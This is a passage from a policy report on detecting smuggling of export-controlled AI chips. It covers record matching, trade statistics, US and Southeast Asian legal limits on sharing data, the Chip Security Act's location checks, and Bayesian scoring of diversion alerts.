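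Even Megaspeed's age is uncertain. Thairath reports that the company was appointed four days after the change of ownership, while Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Nvidia approved it within four days of its creation. A rule that flags newly formed buyers would give different results depending on which date it used.

The founder's name causes another mismatch. Free Malaysia Today calls her Alice Huang and Thairath calls her Huang Le, so a computer comparing the two strings would treat her as two people. Chinese company names can also cause mismatches because the same characters can have several English versions. Foshan Runli Technology trades as Runli Tech on Alibaba and uses "foshanrunli" on Telegram.

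Loose matching creates the opposite error, where a system merges unrelated companies and attaches a smuggler's record to an honest business. Etron in Vietnam has ties to a website that belongs to a Chinese company, ETRON Global, and one of the Chinese buyers in the trade data was Suzhou Etron Technologies. The website is evidence that Etron and ETRON Global are connected. The shared word "Etron" alone isn't evidence of a connection to Suzhou Etron Technologies, since unrelated companies can choose the same name.

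A company's official registration number, where one is available, is a safer key for matching records than its name, because the number usually stays the same when the name changes. An analyst could store the number with the company's name in its original script and every former name with its dates. If only an address, a telephone number or a website connects two firms, the system should mark the match as uncertain until someone reviews it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends searching corporate filings for hidden owners as a check before export, not as ongoing monitoring, so someone would have to repeat the search when an alert came in.

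Matching also limits the usefulness of the government's own lists. The Entity List names foreign organizations that need a license to receive US goods, and sanctions lists name people and companies with which Americans generally may not deal. A match is strong evidence, but the lack of one means little for a recently founded company, which is the kind a smuggler would use.

### Buildings and hidden trackers

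Site records can reveal missing chips even when no document names a smuggler. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reporting cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*, BIS inspectors reportedly found servers that should have been running still sealed in crates at Megaspeed's Malaysian site in late 2024. Observers also found a nearly empty office in Singapore.

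The missing 50,000 chips might be in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. In November 2026, Free Malaysia Today reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Huang. That raises suspicion, but confirming whether any of those chips came from Megaspeed would require their serial numbers.

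Electricity records could narrow down where the missing chips are. Suppose they were all B200s, a Blackwell model, in eight-chip servers that draw about 14 kilowatts each. Running all 6,250 servers would take nearly 90 megawatts, not counting cooling. If no site that Megaspeed owned or rented had that much spare capacity, most of the chips would have to be in boxes or in someone else's building. Public data center lists couldn't show whether such a site existed, especially in China, where Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat the figures in Epoch AI's data as lower bounds.

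US authorities have hidden location devices in selected shipments that they considered at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*. Two people with direct knowledge described the tactic, but Reuters could not establish how often the authorities used it or which agencies took part. Investigators need a warrant or the company's consent to do this.

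A tracker can produce a route within hours, but it may be attached to the packaging and lost if the goods are repacked. The New York smuggling scheme allegedly repacked its servers in unmarked boxes. Investigators track shipments they already suspect, so the share that is diverted is weak evidence about ordinary exports. They may also have good reason not to tell the analyst sorting alerts that a tracker exists.

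### What C4ADS found in open records

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, has tested how much an outsider can learn without government files. For an earlier New York Times investigation, it reviewed more than 100,000 public procurement documents and found buyers that were on the Entity List. Its most recent report, *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), combines Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records.

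The Chinese records show purchases by the final buyers. Between July 2025 and January 2026, universities and research institutions in China bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million. The chips were small parts of much larger contracts, and the purchases went through companies without Nvidia credentials. For example, a state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, awarded a contract for a "refined communications management platform" that included four A100s. The supplier was not an authorized Nvidia distributor as of June 2026, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026).

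Such a contract shows who received a chip but not how it got there. The A100 has been under export controls only since October 2022, so an A100 bought in 2025 could have entered China lawfully years before. Joining its serial number to the manufacturer's delivery record would show whether it did. Other contracts are even vaguer, such as one for a Peking University hospital that lists networking equipment, storage and a Huawei server together as "1 lot."

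In the trade data, Kondi found 50 shipments of restricted chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. The corporate records cover Megaspeed, whose imports were worth $4.6 billion, far more than anything else in the report. That figure does not measure how much was diverted, and Kondi says only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

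Kondi considers the totals almost certainly too low, since they count only chips that the documents mention explicitly, and the procurement records cover about six months. Comparing them with Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, suggests the size of the undercount. Open records can confirm individual diversions, but they are a poor basis for concluding that a buyer has not diverted chips.

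### Evidence about a route

Some trade data are national totals rather than records of individual shipments. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written for Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Economists call such paired records mirror statistics, because one country's exports should roughly match the other's imports.

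Smuggling would explain both the $3.2 billion gap and its direction. Epoch AI notes that selling controlled chips is not illegal within China, so a Chinese importer has less reason to disguise a server than the exporter in Malaysia does. If the exporter declares servers as "computer components" and the importer declares them accurately, the servers appear in China's count but not in Malaysia's.

But mirror statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. Importing countries commonly record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a Hong Kong distributor, which sells it on to Shanghai, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Officials may also classify the same machine under different product codes or leave goods in transit out of the export figures. Importers usually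 include freight and insurance in the value, but that adds only a few percent and cannot explain a sixfold difference. The difference may also include servers that contain no restricted chips.

Trade data could test these explanations. Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore would show whether indirect sales are large enough to fill the gap. The price per machine would help distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones, since an eight-chip AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and an ordinary one far less. Product codes alone are too coarse to do this. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* could not use them to separate AI servers from cheap laptops in Taiwan's exports, and an analyst it quotes suggested that buyers might be rushing to beat a licensing deadline.

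Even if smuggling explains the whole gap, an analyst can't tell from the totals which chips were smuggled. At an illustrative $280,000 per eight-chip server, $3.2 billion would buy about 11,400 servers, or 91,000 chips. The gap can raise the prior probability of diversion, the estimate an analyst starts from before looking at a particular case, but it would do so equally for the university and the four-month-old company in the earlier illustration of two alerts from Malaysia.

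A route-based prior also goes out of date. The 2024–25 figures mostly predate Malaysia's permit requirement, and all predate the US license requirement of November 2026. They are a better guide to chips that entered Malaysia in those years than to chips that will arrive in 2027, when smugglers may prefer another country.

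## Who may lawfully combine these records?

In the United States, BIS can lawfully combine more of these records than anyone else. It holds the license files, can use export filings, and receives bank reports through the Treasury. A chip designer such as Nvidia knows more about the chips but cannot see most of the government's records. Different laws cover different types of records.

| Record | Main rule | Who may receive it | Who may not |
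|---|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry | The customer's contract | Anyone the contract allows; BIS on demand | Others, without the customer's consent |
| License file | 50 U.S.C. 4820(h) | Export enforcement agencies; other federal agencies case by case; congressional committees | The public, unless Commerce finds release to be in the national interest |
| Export filing | 13 U.S.C. 301(g) and 15 CFR 30.60 | Federal agencies for official purposes; the exporter, for details it supplied | Other companies and foreign governments, without Commerce's approval |
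| Suspicious activity report | 31 U.S.C. 5318(g) | The Treasury, law enforcement, bank regulators | Anyone involved in the transaction |
| Trade secrets in government hands | 18 U.S.C. 1905 | Anyone to whom a law authorizes disclosure | Everyone else |

### Company and export records

Telemetry is the data a chip's software sends back, which can include the chip's identity, temperature and location. A contract can let the designer keep this data, match it with sales records or pass it to BIS. A confidentiality clause may stop a designer from volunteering the data, but it can't block a formal demand. Under the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section, 50 U.S.C. 4820, Commerce can issue subpoenas and require records from anyone subject to export law. The contract is less useful after a resale, because someone who buys a server third-hand in Kuala Lumpur may never have agreed to any monitoring.

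The same section protects information that companies give BIS. Officials must withhold license applications, required reports and investigation evidence from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. The rule applies to the government, so a license holder can still show its own license to a supplier.

The section requires officials who obtain information relevant to export enforcement to share it with the other agencies that have enforcement duties, as far as they can without exposing sources and methods. Agencies without those duties can receive it only case by case. A committee of Congress with jurisdiction can obtain the information if its chair or senior minority member asks, but can publish confidential material only if the full committee decides that keeping it secret is contrary to the national interest.

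Title 13 of the U.S. Code (2017) exempts export filings from public disclosure unless the Commerce Secretary finds that secrecy would be contrary to the national interest. Under eCFR's *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*, federal agencies with access may use the filings to detect, investigate and prosecute export violations, which would cover scoring chip alerts. But an exporter may not give the official filing to a private company or a foreign government for any purpose.

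In the Hao Global case, this rule would have kept Lenovo, the seller, from getting the filings from the government or even from an honest buyer. A buyer can still share the invoice or air waybill behind a filing, because the rule covers only the official report. But BIS could compare Lenovo's sales records with the filings directly.

The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information unless a law authorizes it. Violators face up to a year in prison and lose their jobs. Officials may therefore share information as section 4820 authorizes, but they could not show Nvidia what a rival's distributor had sold without such authority. A Commerce regulation could permit more sharing, but the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that such a regulation must rest on power that Congress granted.

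Sellers could also warn each other about failed orders like those in the Georgia case. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act gives banks and other registered financial institutions a legal safe harbor for sharing suspicions of money laundering or terrorist financing. Section 4820 contains no equivalent for chip sellers, who risk a lawsuit if they wrongly accuse a customer.

### Bank reports

Banks report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. Under title 31 of the U.S. Code (2013), neither the bank nor its staff may tell anyone involved in the transaction about the report. FinCEN's confidentiality rule (2010) still allows a report to go to FinCEN and law enforcement. If anyone else subpoenas a report from a money services business, the business must refuse and notify FinCEN, according to FinCEN's *Disclosure Prohibited*.

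FinCEN also controls access within the government. Under the IRS manual, staff may not open or disclose these reports except as FinCEN authorizes. An IRS analyst pleaded guilty in 2019 to disclosing reports without authorization, according to the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel.

Banks already help BIS find smugglers. In November 2023, FinCEN and BIS issued a joint notice that gave banks a new key term to put in reports of suspected export evasion. An earlier term covered only evasion related to Russia. Analysts can search for the new term instead of reading every report for signs of smuggling. BIS uses these reports in its investigations, including those into advanced semiconductors. The notice also listed warning signs that FinCEN said exporters could use in their own checks. Exporters do not see the reports on particular customers, which go only to the government.

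If a bank's report of a payment from Hong Kong to a server buyer raises the buyer's risk score, BIS could reveal the report by sending the score and its reasons to the seller. Leaving out the reason might not be enough, because a seller who knew the formula and the other inputs could work out that something was missing. The safest course would be to keep any score that uses bank reports inside the government. Investigators could also treat the report as a lead and subpoena the payment records, which the ban on disclosing reports does not cover.

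Investigators can also ask banks to search for accounts under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, but only for people who may be involved in terrorism or significant money laundering, according to the TBA Law Blog. A chip that has stopped replying would not be enough on its own to justify a request.

### What the Chip Security Act would change

The Chip Security Act would add location data to what BIS can collect, but the drafts differ on how much companies must report. A July 2025 draft required license holders to tell BIS if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or showed signs of tampering. The March 2026 committee text, which Rehman quotes, went further and required companies to report every failed confirmation that was not fixed within the time allowed for repairs.

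*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered on 28 June for the annual defense bill, provides that the rule "may include" this reporting requirement, where the committee text had "includes." Commerce could therefore leave the requirement out, and designers or operators could then resolve failed checks without telling BIS. The final defense text could follow either version.

Huizenga's version does not settle who must report either. Commerce would have to ask the public who the duty should cover, how companies should securely share information with each other, and how to submit a notification. It could also vary the requirements by region and company, depending on the risk of diversion.

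The government's power to collect records is much clearer. Commerce could record the location and current end user of every covered chip abroad, and could require that information from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export. The July 2025 draft placed that duty only on holders of a license or other authorization. The Congressional Budget Office analyzed the committee text in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) and expected companies without a license to have the requested information readily available.

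Huizenga's version applies section 4820(h) to all of this information, so location records would get the same protection from public release as license files, and officials would have the same duty to share them with other enforcement agencies.

### The dispute over surveillance and security

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which makes the supporters' case, argues that companies would hold the location data and contact the authorities only about credible evidence of diversion or tampering: "There's no real-time data feed to agencies." This fairly describes the reporting duty in the 2025 draft but leaves out the power to keep a record in the same draft. None of these versions requires a live feed, but Huizenga's sets no limit on how often Commerce could ask for updates, so frequent requests could come close to one.

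The Action Fund also points out that chip companies already collect more revealing data, such as power use, which can show when a customer is training a model. A signal-timing check would reveal only a chip's approximate region, within about 50 miles. These points are a good answer to the fear that the check itself would be spyware, but a weaker answer to fears about the government, which can punish a customer and combine a chip's location with licenses, invoices and bank reports.

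Security specialists worry more about the mechanism. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, writing about the 2025 bills, warned that attackers who found a flaw could learn where sensitive chips were or use the mechanism to disrupt them. It compared the plan with the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. In 1994, an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in that access method.

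Supporters reply that a location check only measures how long a signal takes and reads no customer data. It can run in software, so it needs no new hardware. The comparison with Clipper is weak because Clipper was meant to decrypt private communications. Still, any code that answers outside messages can contain bugs, and some of the chips it runs on will be in hospitals and military systems.

Kill switches, which would disable chips remotely, are a separate issue. The Senate's 2025 bill called for a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips function, which the Center saw as a step toward kill switches. Huizenga's version drops that item but still lets Commerce study "any other method" of preventing unauthorized use. The Action Fund overstates the text when it describes the Act as prohibiting kill switches. The clause provides only that nothing in the section directs Commerce to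 require one.

Huizenga's version also exempts chips in the United States. The exemption may not fully remove the risk for American users, because designers sell the same models at home and abroad and may install the same software on both. Designers could address this by leaving the feature off for domestic customers.

The Center also points out that a server's location in Singapore would not show whether the server belongs to Google's or Microsoft's cloud or to a Chinese shell company. Customer records could show this, but collecting them would widen the surveillance that critics fear. A national register of chips would make risk scores more accurate, but a foreign intelligence service that stole it would know who runs America's most advanced chips abroad, and where.

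### Records held in Singapore and Malaysia

Section 4820 allows BIS to investigate abroad only in ways "consistent with applicable law." An American officer has no police powers in a Malaysian data center and needs the host government's permission or the operator's cooperation to look inside. BIS can refuse future licenses to a buyer who turns inspectors away, but doing so won't produce the missing records.

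Data protection law is usually less of an obstacle than it sounds. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act covers information about individuals, so it doesn't protect a server's location or a company's invoice as such, and it largely exempts business contact details. Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act also protects individuals. Since April 2025, companies in Malaysia can send personal data to countries with similar law or equivalent protection. The names of directors or technicians might need care, but serial numbers and reply times usually would not.

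Bank secrecy is harder to get around. Section 47 of Singapore's Banking Act forbids banks from disclosing customer information except in listed circumstances. An employee who breaks the rule can face up to three years in prison, and the maximum under Malaysia's Financial Services Act is five. A Singapore bank therefore can't simply send BIS the account records of a suspicious server buyer, even if it wants to.

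The formal route is for the US Justice Department to ask Singapore for legal assistance. Singapore generally refuses if the conduct would not be a crime under its own law. Breaking an American licensing rule may not be a crime there, but lying to a supplier about where servers are going can be fraud. Singapore's prosecutors alleged fraud in the 917-server case, so investigators there had their own reasons to collect the evidence.

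Financial intelligence units offer a faster channel. FinCEN and its counterparts in Singapore and Malaysia belong to the Egmont Group, an international network for exchanging financial intelligence. The group's principles require a recipient to get the sender's consent before passing information to another agency, so a Singaporean tip to FinCEN does not automatically reach BIS. BIS would also need Commerce's approval to send an export filing to Malaysian customs.

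Some countries also require companies to keep certain data within their borders. Huizenga's version would have Commerce explain how its rules apply in such places and allow flexibility. Companies could store the detailed readings locally and send only the result of each check abroad, but this would not work in China. Its Data Security Law forbids organizations there from giving locally stored data to foreign law enforcement without official approval, so an operator in Shenzhen could not lawfully hand over its logs to clear up an alert unless it had that approval.

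### Who should compute the score?

One option is for the chip designer to score alerts and report only strong suspicions to BIS. The designer could use telemetry, serial numbers, repair records and its distributors' sales reports, and the government would receive little data about innocent customers. But the designer would not see bank reports, other companies' export filings or sales of rival chips. It also earns money from the customers it would be judging. The server maker's compliance team was allegedly deceived in the New York case, which is a good reason not to let one company decide which alerts the government sees.

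Reporting only strong suspicions also loses weak evidence that would matter when combined. Suppose two designers each have one unresolved alert involving the same Malaysian reseller. Neither alert is strong enough to report, so nobody learns that the reseller has lost track of both companies' chips.

BIS could instead score everything by combining both alerts with licenses, filings and bank reports, subject to FinCEN's conditions. It would still lack many foreign records. It would also need a steady supply of location data, which would raise the surveillance objection again and make its database an attractive target for spies.

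A third option is a separate body that receives records from both companies and the government. If it were private, companies could send it telemetry by contract, but it would have no general right to license files or bank reports. The arrangement might work if the body were a government contractor under federal control. Otherwise, Congress would probably have to change the law. Employees of a private body would generally fall outside the Trade Secrets Act, so the new law or the contract would need its own penalties for leaks.

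A federal body could more easily combine these records lawfully. The executive order that created the Export Enforcement Coordination Center, published by govinfo, made it a forum for the agencies that enforce export controls. The center also connects law enforcement with the intelligence agencies and the officials who issue licenses. It could be a useful model, but it coordinates investigations, and a scoring body would also need a feed of alerts from companies. If the new body had no enforcement duties, section 4820 would let it receive license information only case by case, which would be impractical for thousands of alerts.

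In the case of the two alerts from Malaysia, Nvidia might know that the four-month-old company's reseller had lost track of an earlier customer. BIS might know that a bank had reported the company's payments. A private body might know that the same reseller had sold chips from one of Nvidia's rivals, and that those chips had also stopped responding. Only a body with access to all three facts could see how much riskier the company's alert is than the university's.

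A division of labor could come close to combining these records under existing law, if BIS required chip designers to report alerts. The designer would keep the raw telemetry, clear up routine faults and send BIS every alert still unresolved after a fixed period, with the serial numbers, the approved site and the result of the check. BIS would compute the final score and send back only follow-up requests, such as a request for photographs of a rack. The designer would have to send even the alerts that looked harmless, because it could not know which ones matched a bank report.

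## How could the evidence be turned into a score?

An office with all these records would still need a rule for combining them into one score. Scoring chip alerts is only a proposal so far, and every figure in the chip examples here is invented for illustration. Forensic scientists already use the same method to report how strongly a DNA match points to a suspect, and doctors use it to judge how much a test result should change a diagnosis.

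### Joining alerts into cases

Grouping alerts into cases shortens the queue and stops a score from counting the same evidence many times. Suppose a hall in Johor holds 512 chips behind one network connection, and they all stop answering. One cut cable would silence them all, so the analyst has only one piece of evidence. If silence is twice as common among diverted chips as among innocent ones, a program that counted each chip separately would double the odds of diversion 512 times instead of once, multiplying them by a 155-digit number. Thirty daily readings of the same fault should also count as one piece of evidence.

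Computer security teams have the same problem. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), grouping can reduce hundreds of related alerts to a single incident. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, describe how Microsoft ranks the incidents that its Defender security product shows to tens of thousands of organizations. Other software joins the alerts first. The ranking formula then gives repeated signals less and less weight. In an incident of average size, a signal that appears *f* times gets the weight

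*f* × (*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*),

where *k* controls how quickly repetition stops mattering. With *k* set at 1.2 as an illustration, one alert has a weight of 1, ten identical alerts have a weight of about 2.0, and 512 have a weight of about 2.2.

Grouping can also hide a diversion. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) warns that any grouping method will probably put some false alerts together with genuine ones. If 40 of the Johor chips respond from Hong Kong and the other 472 respond from the approved hall, the analyst should split the case in two. Splitting too finely can separate related alerts, as the 41 modest purchases in the Singapore server case show. A sensible compromise is to group alerts that a single event could explain, and to record links between cases that share an owner or reseller.

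### Odds and likelihood ratios

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 1% means odds of 1:99, or 1/99. To turn odds *o* back into a probability, the analyst calculates *o* / (1 + *o*).

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds of diversion, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged. Renooij (2016), in *Evidence Evaluation*, sets out the rule for combining them:

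posterior odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

The prior odds are the odds before the analyst considers the evidence in a particular case, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, by which the probability of diversion given the evidence is

P(evidence | diversion) × P(diversion) / P(evidence).

The formula for an innocent explanation has the same denominator, P(evidence), so dividing one formula by the other cancels it and leaves the likelihood ratio times the prior odds.

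The earlier check, with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, has a likelihood ratio of 90. At a base rate of one in a thousand, an alert raises the odds of diversion from 1:999 to 90:999, which matches the 8% precision found by counting alerts. An analyst who starts from the share of all exported chips that are diverted must include the alert's likelihood ratio, but one who starts from the share of alerted cases that are diversions must leave it out, because that share already reflects the alert.

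### A worked example

Case A involves 512 chips licensed for a site in Malaysia. For several weeks, the location data have put them in another country. The quantity on the air waybill does not match the invoice, the buyer is four months old, and its reseller appeared in an earlier diversion case. One alerted case in a hundred is a real diversion, so the prior is 1%.

| Evidence (illustration) | Share of diversions | Share of innocent alerts | Ratio | Odds so far | Probability so far |
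|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | – | – | 1:99 | 1% |
| Lasting wrong-country reading | 30% | 5% | 6 | 6:99 | 6% |
| Shipment mismatch | 20% | 5% | 4 | 24:99 | 20% |
| New buyer | 30% | 10% | 3 | 72:99 | 42% |
| Reseller seen in an earlier case | 30% | 10% | 3 | 216:99 | 69% |

No single sign makes diversion likely, but together they multiply the odds by 216. The analyst can consider them in any order and get the same result.

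A ratio of 6 would suit chips that appear to be in the wrong country when the reading is near a border. Signal timing can't reliably distinguish Johor Bahru from Singapore, for example, because only a narrow strait separates them. If a chip replied quickly to a server in Hong Kong, the ratio should be much higher.

The prior is the least certain number in the calculation. Tavenner reports that Feldgoise compares chip smuggling to an iceberg and thinks it matters whether 50% or 90% of it is hidden. Suppose investigators confirm diversion in 1% of alerted cases. If they miss half of the real diversions, the true prior is 2%, and if they miss 90%, it is 10%. With the same four signs, the probability of diversion in case A would be 82% with the 2% prior and 96% with the 10% prior.

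If every case has the same prior, an error in that prior changes all the odds by the same factor, so it doesn't change how the cases rank by probability. BIS could therefore rank alerts sensibly before it knows how common diversion is, but it would have much less reason to trust the probabilities themselves.

### When two signs overlap

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent of each other, both among real diversions and among innocent alerts. The last two signs in case A probably aren't, because small new companies often buy through small resellers, and a reseller that diverts chips may set up a new buyer for each deal.

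Suppose 20% of diversions show both signs, and so do 5% of innocent alerts. Together, the two signs then multiply the odds by 4, whereas multiplying their separate ratios gives 9. Among innocent alerts, half of the new buyers also have a reseller of this kind. Once the analyst knows that the buyer is new, the reseller's history therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.33. The combined ratio for case A falls from 216 to 6 × 4 × 4 = 96, and the probability falls from 69% to 49%.

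Renooij measured such errors in simulations with two to four pieces of evidence. Ignoring the links between the pieces changed the estimated probability of seeing that evidence by an average of 0.02 to 0.06, depending on the pattern of links, and by 0.30 at most. Errors in the two halves of a ratio can partly cancel. But a small average error is less reassuring for chips, because the signs are rare among innocent buyers. In case A, assuming independence gives an estimate that 1% of innocent alerts show both signs, when the true share is 5%. The error is only 0.04, but it makes the combination look five times rarer than it is.

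Measuring every combination of signs would be impractical, because ten yes-or-no signs can combine in 1,024 ways, far more than the number of known diversion cases. An analyst could instead group the signs into a few families, such as location, shipment and companies involved, and give each family one ratio. Three signs from the same shell company would then count together.

Overlap between pieces of evidence matters less for ranking alerts than for estimating probabilities. Renooij notes that classifiers that wrongly assume independence still tend to sort cases accurately. But if BIS wants to treat 69% as the actual probability of diversion, for instance to decide whether to stop a shipment, it needs to correct for the overlap.

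### Probability against expected loss

Cases B and C also start from a prior of 1%. Case B is a site with 20,000 chips that stopped responding. It belongs to an established cloud company with a long record of passed inspections, and its combined ratio is 0.2. Case C is one server with 8 chips. It responded within 2 milliseconds to a test server in the wrong country, which gives a ratio of 99, and its invoice names a company that does not exist, which gives a ratio of 9. Its combined ratio is 891.

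| Case (illustration) | Chips | Combined ratio | Probability of diversion | Expected diverted chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 | 96 | 49% | 252 |
| B | 20,000 | 0.2 | 0.2% | 40 |
| C | 8 | 891 | 90% | 7 |

The last column, expected diverted chips, is the probability times the number of chips. Ranking by probability gives the order C, A, B, while ranking by expected diverted chips gives A, B, C. An office that used only probability would check a single server first and leave 512 chips until later.

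Banks face a similar choice. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) gives the example of a transfer with a 10% chance of being fraudulent. The expected loss from letting it through is €100, and treating it as fraud costs €10 in administration, so the bank should treat it as fraud even though it is probably legitimate. In customs, *GraphFC* (2023) also separates the likelihood of fraud from the money at stake. It predicts both a fraud score and the revenue that an inspection would recover for each shipment.

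The number of chips is a rough measure of harm. The office could weight each chip by its TPP, so that a chip with twice the computing power counts double. It could also divide each case's expected diverted chips by the hours needed to review it. If cases A, B and C needed 40, 200 and 4 hours, they would score about 6.3, 0.2 and 1.8 chips per hour, and C would move ahead of B. *A new perspective on classification* (2022) points out that cost-sensitive methods usually leave out how many cases the staff can handle.

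Case C may also matter beyond its eight chips, because investigators who confirm it would learn about the reseller, which may have sold hundreds of other chips. A ranking by expected loss leaves out the value of such leads, so BIS might reserve some time for small cases with strong evidence.

### Where the number of chips belongs

The number of chips belongs mainly in the estimate of harm. If analysts also used it to raise the probability, they would count it twice, and large cloud companies would look suspicious just for being large. A smuggler could also lower their score by splitting an order into small purchases, but this would achieve much less if analysts added up the chips in linked cases.

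The size of an order can sometimes be evidence of diversion, but only in relation to something else, such as the buyer's facilities. An order for 512 chips is unremarkable from a company with a 10-megawatt data center but suspicious from one with a serviced office. In that example, the mismatch between the order and the facility is the evidence and should get its own ratio.

The score should also count only the chips that might be missing, which can be far fewer than the chips on site. The 40 expected diversions in case B come from assuming that either all 20,000 chips have gone or none have. If 19,000 of them responded to a test signal the next morning, only 1,000 would still be in doubt. At the same 0.2% probability, the expected number of diversions would be 2, and case B would rank below case C.

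Under this ranking, the prior can change the order of the cases. With a 10% prior, case A would come first, with about 468 expected diversions against 435 for case B. With a 15% prior, case B would come first, with about 682 against 483. The higher prior raises case B's score more because case A's probability is already close to 100%.

### Missing records

An absent sign and an unknown sign need different treatment. In case A, a shipment mismatch appears in 20% of diversions and 5% of innocent alerts, so matching papers appear in 80% and 95%. The ratio of those two figures is 0.84, so matching papers barely lower the odds of diversion. This makes sense because smugglers can forge documents. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates the effectiveness of document checks as low because a moderately resourced adversary can defeat them alone.

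When a record is missing, the usual choice is a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. That is fair when the record could not exist. For example, a server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia has no US export filing. Similarly, Voltgrid News reports that the signed self-reporting used by Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence works only on the company's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so a missing report from an H100 is not evidence against its owner.

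A ratio of 1 is too low when the buyer is withholding the record. Without the shipment mismatch, case A's combined ratio would be 24 and its probability 20%, so a smuggler could gain by withholding the paperwork. A refusal to hand over records that the buyer must keep should have its own ratio. If 40% of diverters and 10% of innocent buyers refuse, the ratio is 4, the same as for the mismatch, so a smuggler would gain nothing by refusing.

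A search that finds nothing is weak evidence if the database has gaps. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that commercial platforms that search for hidden owners may miss buyers with complex corporate structures. An analyst should record "no match in this database" rather than "no links to China."

### Resellers with a history

A reseller's past is useful evidence but easy to overrate. For example, a reseller whose only reviewed case was a diversion has a diversion rate of 100%, but one case is very little evidence. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar example in which words that had rarely appeared in an email spam filter's training data dominated its results.

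One remedy is to add a block of imaginary average cases to each reseller's record. With 50 such cases and an average rate of 1%, the estimate is

(confirmed diversions + 0.5) / (reviewed cases + 50).

For a reseller with one diversion in one reviewed case, this gives 1.5 / 51, or 2.9%. That is about three times the average, which could be the source of the ratio of 3 in case A. A distributor with three diversions in 1,000 reviewed cases gets 0.33%, a third of the average. Counting appearances in earlier cases would have ranked the distributor as worse.

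This correction matters because sellers differ greatly in size. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the market has only a few major distributors, such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, and a wide network of smaller resellers. The distributors will turn up in many cases because they sell so much, while most resellers will have too few cases for a reliable rate of their own.

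A seller can also appear in a diversion case because a customer deceived it. Under US rules, Nvidia and server makers are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew that the reseller intended to divert the chips. But they must inquire when they see red flags and may not avoid learning the facts. Ignoring an obvious red flag should therefore raise a seller's risk score more than having once sold to a smuggler. The score should also rise less with each additional step between a company and a smuggler. If a smuggler's reseller and all of that reseller's customers were treated as equally suspect, much of the Malaysian market would soon be under suspicion.

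### Country as a stand-in for conduct

A score could give a higher prior to cases from countries with more known smuggling. The new US license requirement for five named countries works in a similar way. A country rule is simple to write and apply, and a country's diversion rate is informative when an analyst knows nothing else about a case.

A country-based prior is a poor substitute for evidence about the buyer. Doubling the prior for Malaysia would raise every Malaysian case relative to cases elsewhere, but it would not help an analyst choose among the Malaysian ones. It could also count the same risk twice, because freight forwarders and new buyers may be more common on the same routes. Official figures on confirmed diversions would partly reflect where investigators had looked. Smugglers can also switch to a country outside the five.

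Another objection to scoring by country is that it penalizes honest buyers. A university in Kuala Lumpur can prove that its servers are running, but it cannot change its location. One solution is to use the country only as a starting point and give it less weight as evidence about the buyer's conduct comes in. Once an analyst knows that a buyer has a working data center, has paid its own invoices and has let inspectors test the machines, its address adds little information.

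### Choosing a type of model

Four kinds of model could combine the evidence, and they differ most in how many confirmed diversions they need.

| Model | Confirmed diversions needed for ten signs | Reasons an analyst can check | Are the probabilities reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert points | None to start | Points for each sign | Only as good as the experts' estimates |
| Rule list | None to start | The rule that applied | It gives ranks; each rule needs its own track record |
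| Logistic regression | Roughly 55 to 500 | A weight for each sign | Usually, with enough cases |
| Random forests, boosted trees, neural networks | Possibly more than 2,000 | Explanations are often approximate | Often too extreme with little data |

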